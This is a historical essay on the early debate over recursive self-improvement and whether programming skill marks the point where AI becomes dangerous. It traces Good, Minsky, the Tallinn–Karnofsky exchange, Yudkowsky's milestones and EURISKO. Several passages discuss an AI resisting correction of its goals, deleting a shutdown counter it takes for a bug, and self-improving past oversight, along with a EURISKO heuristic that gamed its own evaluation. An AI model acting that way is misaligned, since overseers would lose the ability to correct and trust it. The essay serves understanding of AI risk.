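# Programming skill as a danger threshold in the early debate on self-improving AI

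## The question and where it came from

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself or its successor, and the improved version is better at making the next improvement. Scientists have speculated about this since the middle of the twentieth century. If the process continued, a system could go from well below human ability to well above it, perhaps before its makers could correct its flaws. People who took this possibility seriously wanted to know which ability to watch for, and a recurring answer from 1951 to the early 2010s was that the danger begins when a system programs better than the people who built it.

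An AI system is a program written by people, so anyone who programs better than they do could write a better system. If the system itself is the better programmer, it could write a new version of itself, which would then take over the programming and do it better. Programming therefore looks special, because the system need not start out good at persuasion, physics or war. It could redesign itself later to have those abilities. Each step can fail, and much of the disagreement is about which one does.

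### A program that repairs itself

Suppose a programmer writes a tool that checks other programs for faults. The tool reads files line by line, but a mistake in its loop makes it stop one line early, so it never checks the last line. The programmer also supplies test files, each with a planted fault and a note of where it is. The programmer then gives the tool its own source file. The tool runs the tests, misses the fault planted in a last line, tries changes to the loop until it handles every test file correctly, and saves the corrected version over the old one. The new version is better at finding faults than the version that made the repair, because it can also find any second fault in the last line of its own source file.

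The tool has improved itself, and that improvement helps it make the next one. It will probably not get much further, because it relies on a limited set of tests that a human chose. Where no test applies, it has no way to distinguish a good change from a bad one.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorts software that changes itself into three grades. Some programs only modify themselves, like a virus that rewrites its own code to escape detection. Others improve, but with diminishing returns. Recursive self-improvement, in his strict sense, requires a system to get better at getting better, and he knew of no working example. He illustrates diminishing returns with an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other people's code to make it run faster. Running it on its own code might make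 it 20 per cent more efficient, a second pass might add 3 per cent, and after a few more passes the gains would stop. These are rough figures, not measurements. The first two passes would make the compiler about 24 per cent more efficient in total, whereas ten passes of 20 per cent each would make it about six times as efficient. The gains run out because the faster compiler still applies the same optimisations, only sooner.

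Several other terms recur in the debate. An *intelligence explosion* is the rapid rise far beyond human ability that recursive self-improvement might produce, although the compiler example shows that the process can start without leading to an explosion. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a system that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work. A *seed AI*, a term coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an AI that starts below human level and is designed to understand and improve its own design. The discussion site LessWrong defines it as an AGI that rewrites its own source code without human intervention, but adds that it would probably begin with minimal intelligence, so it would become an AGI in the sense used here only later. A *hard takeoff* is a climb from below to well above human intelligence that needs little further human input. Many writers add that it is too fast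 to correct, but this is a separate claim, since a climb could need no human help and still take decades.

### Von Neumann, Good and Minsky

The idea of a critical level is older than the idea that programming marks it. In September 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann gave a lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, about machines that build machines. Experience with factories suggests that a builder must be more complicated than its product, because it has to contain both a full description of the product and the means to carry it out. But living things reproduce without losing complexity, and over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more complicated.

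Von Neumann's solution was a machine with three parts. One part builds whatever a set of instructions specifies, another copies the instructions, and a controller runs both and puts the copy into the new machine. Given instructions for building itself, the whole machine reproduces, and changes to the instructions produce different offspring. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, published after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), he concluded that there is a "critical size". Below it, each machine can only make simpler ones, but above it, synthesis "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each machine making others more complex and more capable than itself. He guessed that the minimum number of parts ran into the millions, and admitted that the idea would stay vague until somebody defined complication properly.

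Later writers on AI often quote this passage, but it supports their claims less than they suggest. Von Neumann was discussing assembly from floating parts, not software or intelligence. He showed that a maker can in principle produce something more complicated than itself. He did not address how quickly it would do so or whether the product would be more intelligent.

He did discuss machines that find their own errors, telling an audience in 1948 that a second machine can watch the first, but that the second machine's errors then go unchecked. One partial remedy is to run three machines in step and take the majority result. If each makes one error in 10^10 operations and a problem takes 10^12, a single machine will make about 100 errors. The chance that two of the three err at the same step, anywhere in the problem, is about 3 × 10^-8, or one in 33 million. This works against random breakdowns,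 but three copies of the fault-finder described above would all skip the last line, so a majority vote would not reveal the error.

The idea that programming skill marks a threshold goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In a 1951 review of D. R. Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines* for the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, Good wrote that the threshold between a machine that is a man's intellectual inferior and one that is his superior "would probably be reached if the machine could do its own programming". He did not mention danger, but Turing did that same year. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes Turing as expecting that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. The quoted passage does not single out any particular skill.

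Good took the sentence in the 1951 book review seriously. When he predicted an "explosive development in science" in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he cited the page of the review as a source for the idea. He cited the review again in his 1965 paper, at the sentence that introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion".

The ability that the machine was supposed to need changed between 1951 and 1965. In a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company issued as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to design a better one. In 1962 he proposed to educate a machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) set a broader requirement, defining an ultraintelligent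 machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The 1965 argument is safer than the 1951 remark because it assumes more. A machine that beats everyone at every intellectual task beats them at machine design by definition, whereas the 1951 remark depends on one skill leading to the rest. Good also had a reason to stop relying on programming, because he had come to expect that the first such machine would contain a vast artificial neural network and that its instructors would teach it by reward and correction, much as people teach a child. In 1962 he had already suspected that programming techniques alone might not be enough.

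I. J. Good's 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In his 1958 lecture he had left open whether the machines would bring Utopia or exterminate the human race, and thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. His predicted dates were poor (in 1962 he guessed 1978). He allowed that machine intelligence might reach a ceiling, but thought it more likely than not that there was none.

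In *Scientific American* in September 1966, the MIT computer scientist Marvin Minsky argued that a program would need two things to improve itself substantially: at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems, and some ability to recognise an improvement. The magazine reprinted part of his answer fifty years later in *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. Minsky saw no reason in principle why a machine should lack either ability, though he wrote that the programs of 1966 could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once programs could genuinely improve themselves, "a rapid evolutionary process" would begin, and he was unsure whether people could keep control of the result. In a further sentence, which Yampolskiy quotes, Minsky called this point a threshold and said it was hard to tell how close it was.

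Minsky's second condition is the one the fault-finder meets only with help, because a human wrote its tests. Good had met the same problem in 1958. A machine that rewards itself for finding a better way to classify its experience needs a way to judge whether the new classification is better. Good could cite a mathematical measure for points that fall into neat clusters, but he said that such a measure is not easy to provide for anything more general. Skill at writing code does not obviously give a machine that measure.

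### Four meanings of "threshold"

Good's threshold in 1951 was a line between lesser and greater intelligence, while Minsky's was the start of a process. In the later debate, people also used "threshold" to mean a warning or a rule for action. It helps to distinguish these four meanings because people sometimes misunderstood each other by using the word differently.

A threshold can be the *self-sustaining point*, where each improvement makes possible another at least as large and the process no longer needs people. Minsky meant this, and so, for complexity, did von Neumann. An ability might mark the point exactly and still be useless as a warning. Good described such a case in 1958. He thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near the critical size. In that case the world would pass from having no good machines to having plenty of superb ones after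 "only a very short transition period". Anybody waiting for that ability to appear would learn of the danger by being in it. (Good's advice was to work on imitating intelligence with ordinary computers, so as to lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.)

A *warning* is an ability that appears before the self-sustaining point is reached. Minsky's observation about the programs of 1966 suggests an example. If programs had appeared a few years later that could improve others nearly as complicated as themselves, that would have been a good reason to think the point was close, even though such programs might have been unable to improve themselves.

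A *trigger* is the ability at which people have committed to do something, such as pause the work or tighten security. Yudkowsky's 2001 milestones were triggers. A trigger has to come early enough, and people have to be able to agree that it has happened, but it does not have to be harmful. For example, a laboratory could sensibly promise to admit outside inspectors as soon as a system solves a fixed set of programming problems, even though solving them would hurt nobody.

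The last threshold is the *danger level*, at which a system can do serious harm as it stands, whatever it might later become. A system can reach this level while still far from self-sustaining improvement. The self-rewriting virus, for example, can damage a great many computers without getting better at anything.

"It programs better than its builders" could be a threshold in any of these senses. For example, evidence that it is a good trigger does not show that it is the self-sustaining point. Someone who denies that it starts an explosion may still accept it as a warning.

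### Where the debate took place

Good, Minsky and von Neumann wrote for other scientists, and the subject did not become a field. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a 2023 history of research on AI and human survival, calls most of the thinking before 2000 extremely speculative. The later debate took place largely on the internet. The Extropians mailing list, which dates from the early 1990s, brought together transhumanists, people who want to use technology to go beyond human limits. Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, ran a later list, SL4, and in 2000 co-founded the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's mission changed between 2000 and 2012 from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk from unfriendly AI. From 2006 Yudkowsky argued with the economist Robin Hanson on the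 blog Overcoming Bias, and in 2009 much of the discussion moved to LessWrong. Other participants included Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build an AGI, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype, argued in 2011 that programming was the skill to watch. The members of this small circle read one another closely, so those who named the same threshold did not reach it independently.

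## The case that programming skill is the threshold

The argument that the danger begins when a system programs better than its builders has four premises:

1. An AI system is a program.
2. A system that programs better than its makers can improve that program more than they can.
3. The improved version programs better still, so it can make a further improvement.
4. A program can run faster than a person works, and anyone with enough computers can copy it, so many fast programmers can work on the next version at once.

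If all four hold, a system that overtakes its makers at programming will keep improving without their help. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts instead from Good's 1965 argument, which requires a machine smart enough to make itself smarter. Anyone who makes programming the threshold has to show that this one skill can substitute for general intelligence.

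The premise that an AI is a program is fairly safe, even for a system that learns, like the neural network Good expected. Much of such a system's ability comes from what it has learned rather than from code somebody wrote, but the learning procedure is itself a program, and whoever writes a better one can train a better learner.

Copying and speed multiply whatever the system can already do. Suppose ten people build a system that programs only as well as one of them. A hundred copies, each working ten times as fast as a person, would do the work of a thousand such people if the work divided neatly, which it seldom does. So the threshold could lie below "better than its builders". But copying cannot supply a missing ability, so a thousand copies of Yampolskiy's optimising compiler would all find the same optimisations.

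The process also has to reach the self-sustaining point, where each improvement leads, on average, to at least one more of the same size. If each leads to only 0.9 of another, the first improvement produces ten in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) and the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, borrowed the term "criticality" from nuclear physics, where a chain reaction sustains itself once each split atom splits at least one more on average. He thought an AI might make a huge jump in intelligence after reaching such a "threshold of criticality", and recalled that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as moonshine in 1933, nine years before the first reactor ran. Because criticality is a ratio between one round of improvement and the next, a system could reach it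 through programming or anything else that makes it better at improving itself.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that a better programmer can improve the system more than its makers can. This is true if the makers are limited by their programming skill. If a team knows what program it wants but writes it slowly and with many faults, a better programmer would get further. But if the team can write anything it thinks of within a day and has no idea what to try next, a better programmer would get stuck at the same point.

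Whether the premise is plausible depends on what "programming" includes. If it means only writing, testing and debugging code to a given design, the premise fails for the team that has run out of ideas. If it also includes inventing new algorithms, the premise is much more plausible, but the threshold is also much higher. Even then the premise is uncertain. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, writing about how far anyone can understand intelligence, left open whether superhuman AIs would have a large advantage over humans in designing still more powerful AI algorithms. Anna Salamon worked at the Singularity Institute, so the institute's critics were not the only people to raise this doubt.

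### Tallinn's argument with Karnofsky

Jaan Tallinn defended the importance of programming skill in a long argument with Holden Karnofsky. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains an edited transcript of their call on 10 May 2011 and their emails up to 24 June. Karnofsky wanted to know whether the Singularity Institute's work was likely to be useful, which depended partly on how a hard takeoff would happen. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. He suspected that the institute's concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would not apply at all to what actually happened.

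On the call, Karnofsky proposed a computer that works out the consequences of possible actions and reports them to people instead of acting. Such a system is usually called an *oracle*. Tallinn answered that it would be hard to rule out harmful side effects if the system could inspect and rewrite its own source code. Karnofsky objected that this assumed a particular kind of takeoff. Tallinn agreed that there could be others, and gave the example of scientists whose minds run as software quickly building their own AGI.

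Two days later Karnofsky described a takeoff in which no program rewrites itself. He wrote that once people worked out how to make a computer do arithmetic, computers far surpassed humans at it practically overnight. If people came to understand prediction equally well, they could write a superhuman predictor in the same way. Tallinn had not considered this before. He wanted to know how powerful such a system could be, and in particular whether it could program computers better than humans can.

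Tallinn answered on 13 May by sorting oracles according to whether they can foresee the effects of changes to their own source code and hardware better than their developers can. If an oracle can't, he wrote, it is not really more powerful than its creators, and he would not call its arrival a takeoff. If it can, and makes the changes, the result is the classical recursive hard takeoff. The third case is an oracle that could improve itself but does not. Tallinn at first attributed this to protective mechanisms. When Karnofsky asked why a simple prediction program would need any, Tallinn revised the case on 15 May to allow for any reason, including the lack of a drive to improve.

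Tallinn thought such restraint would be unstable. Somebody could write a trivial "master" program that asks the oracle for improvements to its own code and installs them, and the oracle would then be improving itself. Or the master program could repeatedly ask which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. That catastrophe would involve no self-improvement, so Tallinn was not claiming that self-improvement is the only danger. He also thought a self-improving system was more likely to come first, because it is easier to build a superintelligent program with the help of its own early versions.

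To pass Tallinn's test, a system has to know which changes will be improvements, not just write code quickly or neatly. This is close to what Minsky asked for in 1966. But Tallinn's conclusion about oracles that fail the test goes too far. A machine might be no better than its developers at judging changes to its own code and still far outdo them at designing drugs or weapons. It would not be improving itself, but it would be more powerful than its creators in important ways. Karnofsky made a similar point in his later emails.

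Karnofsky compared his oracle to Google Maps, which plans a route and displays it but does not drive the car. Tallinn replied on 25 May with questions suggesting that it would be rather trivial to add a main loop that uses the predictions to pursue a goal. He also suggested that the obvious way to make the system more powerful, and by far the easiest for a developer who did not worry about safety, was to ask it how to improve its own source code. If several groups had such systems, he argued, each would be under pressure to improve its system's predictions and to cut the time the system spent waiting for a human.

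The next day he explained that he was trying to show that Karnofsky's system was one of two things. It was either an oracle in disguise, which seemed safe only because the two of them were imagining it at work in a narrow domain, or a limited AI, "safe only due to being significantly below human level in some crucial aspect". His examples were programming ability and the ability to model or predict humans.

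A system might behave well only because it programs badly. Its developers might credit their design instead, and they would lose that protection as its programming improved. But programming is only one of Tallinn's two examples, and by the same reasoning, a system that programmed badly but predicted people very well would not be safe either.

In June, Karnofsky wrote that he did not think programming was the main challenge in improving one's own source code. Tallinn responded on 21 June by defining an algorithm as a sequence of instructions that turns input into data or actions, a program as an implementation of an algorithm, and programming as constructing or modifying a program. He counted algorithm design as a sub-task of programming. Under this broad definition, a system that writes excellent code to somebody else's design may still be far short of the threshold.

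By then Tallinn had also accepted that Karnofsky's system was a full AGI, better than the best human teams at every intellectual task, including programming itself. Given that assumption, it mattered less whether the system could improve itself than whether anything would lead it to do so. Tallinn thought the possibility would clearly occur to a system at or above human level, and that the developers would think of it even if the system did not. Software teams are always looking for programming talent, so a team with an early AGI would try to use it as a programmer. He pictured a long process of revision, as in other complex software projects, rather than someone designing an algorithm, typing it in and pressing F5 to run it. Early versions would help to build later ones, which he had earlier compared to using compilers to compile the compilers themselves.

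This is Tallinn's best point, because it assumes only that people under pressure use the best programmer they have, and nothing about what an AI wants. But those people remain involved, and as long as they choose the tasks and approve the results, they can slow or stop the work. Karnofsky expected them to review the system's suggestions in this way. Relying on an AI programmer leads to a hard takeoff only if people eventually stop supervising it, which is why the pressure to cut waiting time matters.

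Tallinn wrote that a system might cause an intelligence explosion just by programming another AGI, without changing itself. This is a problem for plans to prevent self-improvement by locking a system out of its own source code, because a system that knows how to write an AGI can do so in a new file.

On 22 June Tallinn suggested setting aside AGI's programming ability as an auxiliary point and focusing on Karnofsky's oracle, including how likely it was to be the first AGI. The two still held very different views on this when they agreed to publish two days later.

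### Coding, AI design or general intelligence

Other writers described much the same loop but disagreed about which ability starts it. For Yudkowsky, it was skill at AI design. In his 2008 post *What I Think, If Not Why*, which lists his positions without the arguments for them, he held that an AI becomes able to improve itself strongly and sustainably at, or probably well before, the point where it could write its own textbooks on AI theory. That point is an upper limit because an AI beyond it could understand and improve every step of its own design. He also described intelligence as mostly a matter of architecture, and architecture as mostly a matter of deep insights, so a fast and accurate coder without such insights would not qualify.

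Elsewhere he compared an AI below this level to a baby. If it had to improve itself, it would stall almost at once, so its programmers use their own knowledge to improve it until it can make improvements large enough to lead to others.

The 2008 list also connects the threshold to danger. In what Yudkowsky called the default case, researchers with shallow insights build an AI that starts to improve itself haphazardly. Each change makes it more capable on balance, but some may alter its values. Later it becomes smart enough to guarantee that its changes preserve its values, which then stay fixed even if they have already changed. The harm comes from the period when the AI can improve itself but can't yet ensure that its values stay the same.

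He expected the climb to be fast by human standards if it happened at all. A processor running at two billion steps a second completes about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century, which he regarded as a narrow range. But he wrote that his core argument would still hold if the climb took two years rather than a week. One commenter pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. The reply was that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

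Another commenter argued that an AI that learned to streamline the loops in its code might then have nothing left to improve, which is the same problem as in the optimising compiler example. Someone answered that each optimisation would make the next one quicker to find, but conceded that later ones might be harder to find and worth less. Yudkowsky replied that he had already made the point about loops. He and his critic therefore agreed that skill at streamlining code is not the threshold.

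In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote that the self-improvement loop would start with an AI that is better than humans at designing AI. Such a system would have a reason to improve itself whatever its final goal, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. Skill at AI design is close to what Tallinn meant by programming, but very different from skill at coding.

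Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) does not tie the turning point to a particular skill. Bostrom treated the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the design effort that goes into improving it, divided by how strongly the system resists improvement:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

At first, people supply most of the effort to improve the system. The *crossover* is the point after which the system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions. From then on, each gain in capability increases the effort going into the next improvement, so growth speeds up unless recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, rises as well. Bostrom thought the crossover might come some time after the system roughly matched an ordinary adult.

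One of his examples suggests why the builders' own skill level might be special. An AI has two parts, one with methods for particular problems and one that reasons generally, and it always uses the better answer. While the general part is weaker, improving it makes no difference to the results. Once it overtakes the specialised part, the whole system improves as fast as the general part does. If human programmers take the place of the specialised part, a machine programmer contributes nothing until it is better than they are, and from then on progress depends on how fast the machine improves. But real teams give routine jobs to their weaker programmers, so a machine could speed up development long before it was the best programmer on the team.

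*Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes the crossover as the point at which a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs. In its example, if Google made its search 10 per cent faster and its staff spent 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05 per cent of its time and make its next improvements about 1.0005 times as fast. The same arithmetic applies to programming. If a team spends a fifth of its hours on coding and a machine halves that time, the team saves a tenth of its hours. A system could therefore code better than everyone who built it and still be well short of the crossover, because most of the team's work is not coding.

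The post also breaks Bostrom's argument into ten steps, which its author did not think formed a coherent argument. The author considered the most controversial step to be the assumption that progress before the crossover will either be explosive itself or bring the crossover close. A commenter adds that many projects receive increasing effort without any of them rivaling the rest of the world as a source of useful inputs to its own work.

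Another comment there supports a narrower threshold, skill at optimising algorithms. Its writer saw no reason why the first program with that skill should also be a complete AI with aims in the real world. Such a program could work on its own source code as an abstract task and ignore everything else. If that is right, people should watch for this skill, since general intelligence might come later or not at all. But the program would still have to judge which of its new algorithms were better, the problem Good met in 1958.

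Yudkowsky returned to the question in September 2021, when Tallinn sent comments on a debate between him and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI that reaches a high enough level will very probably go on to superintelligence, unless somebody has made it accept correction. He thought this level should not be very far above human, and might be below it. For example, he thought John von Neumann could very likely reach superintelligence if he had access to his own source code and could run some chains of thought at high speed and try out different branches of himself, though he might hold back for fear of damaging his own goals. Yudkowsky thought people noticeably less clever might manage it too, and that an AI with separate parts that are easy to test might start from a level that was in some sense below human.

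In this version the critical ability is general intelligence, and access to the code only helps. Yudkowsky was confident only about systems well above von Neumann's level, and became less sure the further below it a system was. He added that his uncertainty did not mean an AI had to reach that level, since deep learning had advanced faster and earlier in the 2010s than he had suggested in his debate with Hanson. So his firm prediction sets only an upper limit on the point where self-improvement becomes self-sustaining, and the process he feared could already have begun by the time a system was clearly better than the best human minds.

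## The case for acting before any threshold

If nobody can say in advance where self-improvement becomes self-sustaining, it is risky to wait until an AI has any particular ability, including programming, before acting. Yudkowsky had reached this view by 2001, twenty years before he answered Tallinn's comments. He wanted developers to finish their safety work before an AI gained the first ability that might conceivably start a hard takeoff, even if that ability probably wouldn't start one.

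### The milestones of August 2001

In *Milestones for GISAI*, a message to the SL4 list, Yudkowsky (2001) described the stages he expected in building a seed AI. First the parts work separately, then together to produce a single thought that the programmers have planned in advance. Later the AI forms its own concepts, such as "three" from groups of billiard balls. He guessed that someone could teach it tic-tac-toe well before it formed the concept of number.

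He divided the work into three stages. In the first, the programmers try to reach general intelligence while the AI modifies itself without understanding, using rules of thumb to improve other rules of thumb. In the second, the AI uses its general intelligence to understand its own design and replaces the programmers' code with its own machine code. In the third, it passes human intelligence as its skills, especially in design, rise to human level or as it acquires more computing power.

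The most important deadline falls in the second stage. The programmers have to make the goal system structurally complete before, and ideally long before, the AI writes its own machine code or "displays significant creativity in self-modelling".

"Structurally" refers to a distinction between the content and the structure of Friendliness in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length design published that June. Yudkowsky calls an AI "Friendly" if it benefits people and does not harm them, however capable it becomes. The *content* of Friendliness is whatever leads the AI to the right decision in a particular case. The *structure* makes the AI want to learn which decisions are right, and lets it accept that its programmers may have described them badly. An AI with the whole structure could still know very little about ethics, which is why he thought the programmers could build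 the structure so early.

Yudkowsky wanted programmers to act early because an AI may come to resist correction. An AI clever enough to understand its own goals may see that it is less likely to achieve them if somebody changes them. Programmers who wait until then would have to alter a system that has a reason to stop them. If they act sooner, they can build the AI to treat what they tell it as evidence about what its goals should be. The move to machine code is a natural last chance, because Yudkowsky expected the work after that to look more like teaching than programming. This argument does not depend on a fast takeoff, since a slowly improving AI could resist correction too.

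In the same message he rejected defining the start of a hard takeoff as the moment an AI edits its own code. An AI built to his design would edit itself from the first stage, so by that definition the takeoff would begin before the AI had any general intelligence. The same edit could start a rise well past human intelligence or lead to no further improvement, and nobody could tell which from the edit alone.

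He gave three estimates of when a takeoff might begin. Someone making a cautious forecast of progress should assume that humanlike intelligence arrives only in the third stage, after a great deal of work. Someone designing safeguards should assume that a takeoff could begin in the second stage or even the first. He himself guessed that it would begin after the AI had broadly humanlike intelligence, but significantly before it was equal to a human. *Creating Friendly AI* explains why the first two estimates differ with the analogy of a toll bridge. The owners, to be cautious about revenue, assume that half as many people as expected will drive across, while the engineers, to be cautious about strength, assume ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks.

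The whole case depends on a distinction made at the end of the message, between abilities that are *sufficient* for a hard takeoff and abilities that are *necessary* for one. Yudkowsky thought he knew how to build several abilities that should be sufficient, but he did not know whether they were necessary. An AI that lacks an ability people need in order to think may still be dangerous, because AIs have advantages that people lack. For example, a child has to learn to count before learning long division, but a pocket calculator can divide without learning to count.

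Even if an AI that programs better than its builders would certainly take off, that is only the latest point by which they must be ready. An AI that programs worse than they do might still take off in some other way.

### Controlled ascent

Yudkowsky also planned for developers who missed the deadline. They could use a *controlled ascent*, a temporary pause in self-improvement while the programmers bring the goal system up to date. He argued in *Creating Friendly AI* that they might need it because an AI's ability to take off depends on its computing power and its skill at rewriting its own source code, not on how much it has learned about being Friendly. He came close to making programming skill the threshold, but he set no fixed level, because a less skilled AI could take off on a more powerful computer. On this view, the longer it takes to develop AI, the less intelligent the system could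 be when it takes off.

For a primitive system, he proposed an "improvements counter" that goes up by one each time the system creates or improves a rule of thumb, successfully adjusts a setting or makes a discovery. In his example, the system makes 1,000 improvements on a normal day. If it makes 50,000 within 24 hours, the counter pages the programmers, saves the system and shuts it down. The program checks the total after every improvement rather than every hour, because a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour.

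He then refined the plan so that the counter would include only improvements the programmers had not yet approved. They could let a fast run continue by repeatedly confirming that all looked well. They could also take two weeks off, since the system would normally make only 14,000 improvements in that time. They would get a preliminary alert at 10,000. At 50,000 the system would stop trying to improve itself but keep running, and it would shut down only if the count still reached 51,000.

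Yudkowsky called this counter a makeshift safeguard and listed several ways it could fail. It counts improvements without measuring their size, so it would not catch a takeoff that consisted of a few very good ones. If each improvement makes the system 0.001 per cent more capable, the system is about 1.6 times as capable when the counter stops it after 50,000 improvements. If each adds 0.01 per cent, it is nearly 150 times as capable by then. The system might also mistake the counter for a bug and delete it.

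A more advanced AI would notice that something had switched off its self-improvement, and might see this as a fault to repair. It would therefore need its own reason to slow down, namely that too much change without outside guidance might make it unFriendly. So the pause, too, depends on a goal system designed beforehand. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during such a pause.

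In late 1998, Billy Brown suggested on the Extropians list that people should stay in charge of every step. He would start with a program that writes code, sell it as a programmer's tool, and use the money to pay for research. After several years of work, the program might be good enough to turn into a seed AI. Instead of letting it improve itself freely, its makers would choose each improvement, tell the AI to write it, and add the new code themselves.

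An advantage of Brown's plan is that nobody needs to solve the problem of goals first. In 2001 Yudkowsky considered part of his own solution very tentative, and a rule that requires developers to finish their safety work is hard to follow if they cannot tell when it is finished. But Brown's reviewers would have to understand the code they add, under the same pressure to save time that Tallinn later described. Brown thought the arrangement would give people about a decade of benefits, but that they would eventually make a sentient AI without meaning to.

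### How deep the changes go

Discussion of the subject resumed on the SL4 list in February 2002. Ben Goertzel, who was designing an AI called Novamente, distinguished three depths of self-modification. A human brain can learn new ways of learning, but its basic mechanisms stay fixed. A more flexible brain could also add new neurotransmitters or change how its neurons conduct signals. At the greatest depth, a brain could rebuild itself molecule by molecule and replace its neurons with something else.

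In *Re: Seed AI milestones*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied that the brain that only learns is *weakly* self-improving, while the other two are *strongly* self-improving. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) defines these terms by distinguishing the improver from the material it improves. In weak self-improvement, the material accumulates and makes further additions easier, but the improver stays about the same. Human culture has grown this way, while human brains have hardly changed. In strong self-improvement, the additions make the improver itself more intelligent.

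If the distinction is sound, the history of culture is a poor guide to how fast an AI would improve. Cultural knowledge has grown roughly exponentially, but strong self-improvement could be slower than that at first and faster later. This supports early caution, because an AI that improved slowly at first might still speed up. But Yudkowsky also concluded that an unintelligent program was unlikely to improve by itself, and that human programmers would probably do almost all the useful work in the early stages. So on his account, a takeoff from a very primitive system was possible but improbable.

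Yudkowsky also argued in the paper that people are poor programmers because they lack a sense that perceives code the way eyes perceive a scene. He suggested that an AI with such a sense might surpass them at programming before it matched them in general ability.

Others on the list doubted that anyone could draw these lines clearly. Christian Szegedy (2002), in the same thread, noted that nearly all reasonably complex computing systems can perform the same computations, so the depths can differ only in efficiency. To show a difference, Goertzel would have to choose some tasks, measure how efficiently each kind of system did them, and prove that one could not do as well as another. Szegedy thought such proofs almost impossible. The following month, in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*, Goertzel (2002) offered informal definitions and conceded that he was not sure how much a mathematical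 version would add.

Goertzel's plans for Novamente show why the depth of self-modification matters to anyone looking for a threshold. In a passage that Samantha Atkins (2002) quoted in her reply, he explained that the system would at first leave its C++ source code alone and rewrite the higher-level programs that controlled its thinking. These programs would run about a hundred times more slowly than C++ but would be easier to manage. Changes to them could make a system better at improving itself, but anyone waiting for an AI to edit its source code would have missed them. Atkins added that even human experts knew little about modifying software to meet a goal, beyond some small optimisations and rules of thumb.

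### EURISKO

Eugene Leitl, another participant in the 2002 thread, asked whether anyone had reason to expect better results than "Lenat & Co". Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had written the best-known program that rewrote its own methods. His earlier program AM, from 1976, started with set theory and used *heuristics*, rules of thumb about which ideas to explore, to rediscover concepts such as prime numbers. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and John Seely Brown blamed AM's limits on its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it discovered.

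Lenat's remedy was to make heuristics themselves a subject of study. *The Nature of Heuristics* explains that a program could investigate them because it could record its own behaviour and inspect the results, whereas it could not carry out an experiment in molecular biology. In *EURISKO*, Lenat described the resulting program, which applied the method to several fields besides mathematics.

The most famous of these was Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players design fleets of warships and fight with them. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, by the journalist George Johnson for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, describes how the program simulated a battle, analysed the result, adjusted the fleets and tried again. It discovered, for example, that armour could easily protect ships against energy guns. Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg report in an Alignment Forum entry that EURISKO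 won the competition two years in a row. The organisers changed the rules a week before the second contest, and afterwards told Lenat they would cancel the event if he entered again.

Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg also describe a heuristic that listed itself as the creator of other, useful heuristics so that EURISKO would use it more often. Good had warned in 1958 that a machine needs a way to judge its own changes. This heuristic was a change that exploited EURISKO's method of judging, and an improvements counter might have recorded it as progress.

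Yudkowsky wrote in *Creating Friendly AI* that Lenat took "a real (albeit tiny) risk" when he first switched EURISKO on. Nobody had run such a program before, and if its self-improvement had taken off, nothing in its design would have made it Friendly. He compared this with the fear during the Manhattan Project that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The chance was allegedly three in a million, but physicists took it seriously enough to calculate it and write a paper. As far as he knew, nobody had considered the risk from EURISKO, which he found disturbing.

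The comparison is fair as a complaint about attitudes. But the physicists could calculate the risk because they had a theory of how fires and nuclear reactions spread. Nobody had a comparable theory of intelligence, so nobody could have written an equivalent paper on EURISKO or had a good basis for saying how tiny its risk was.

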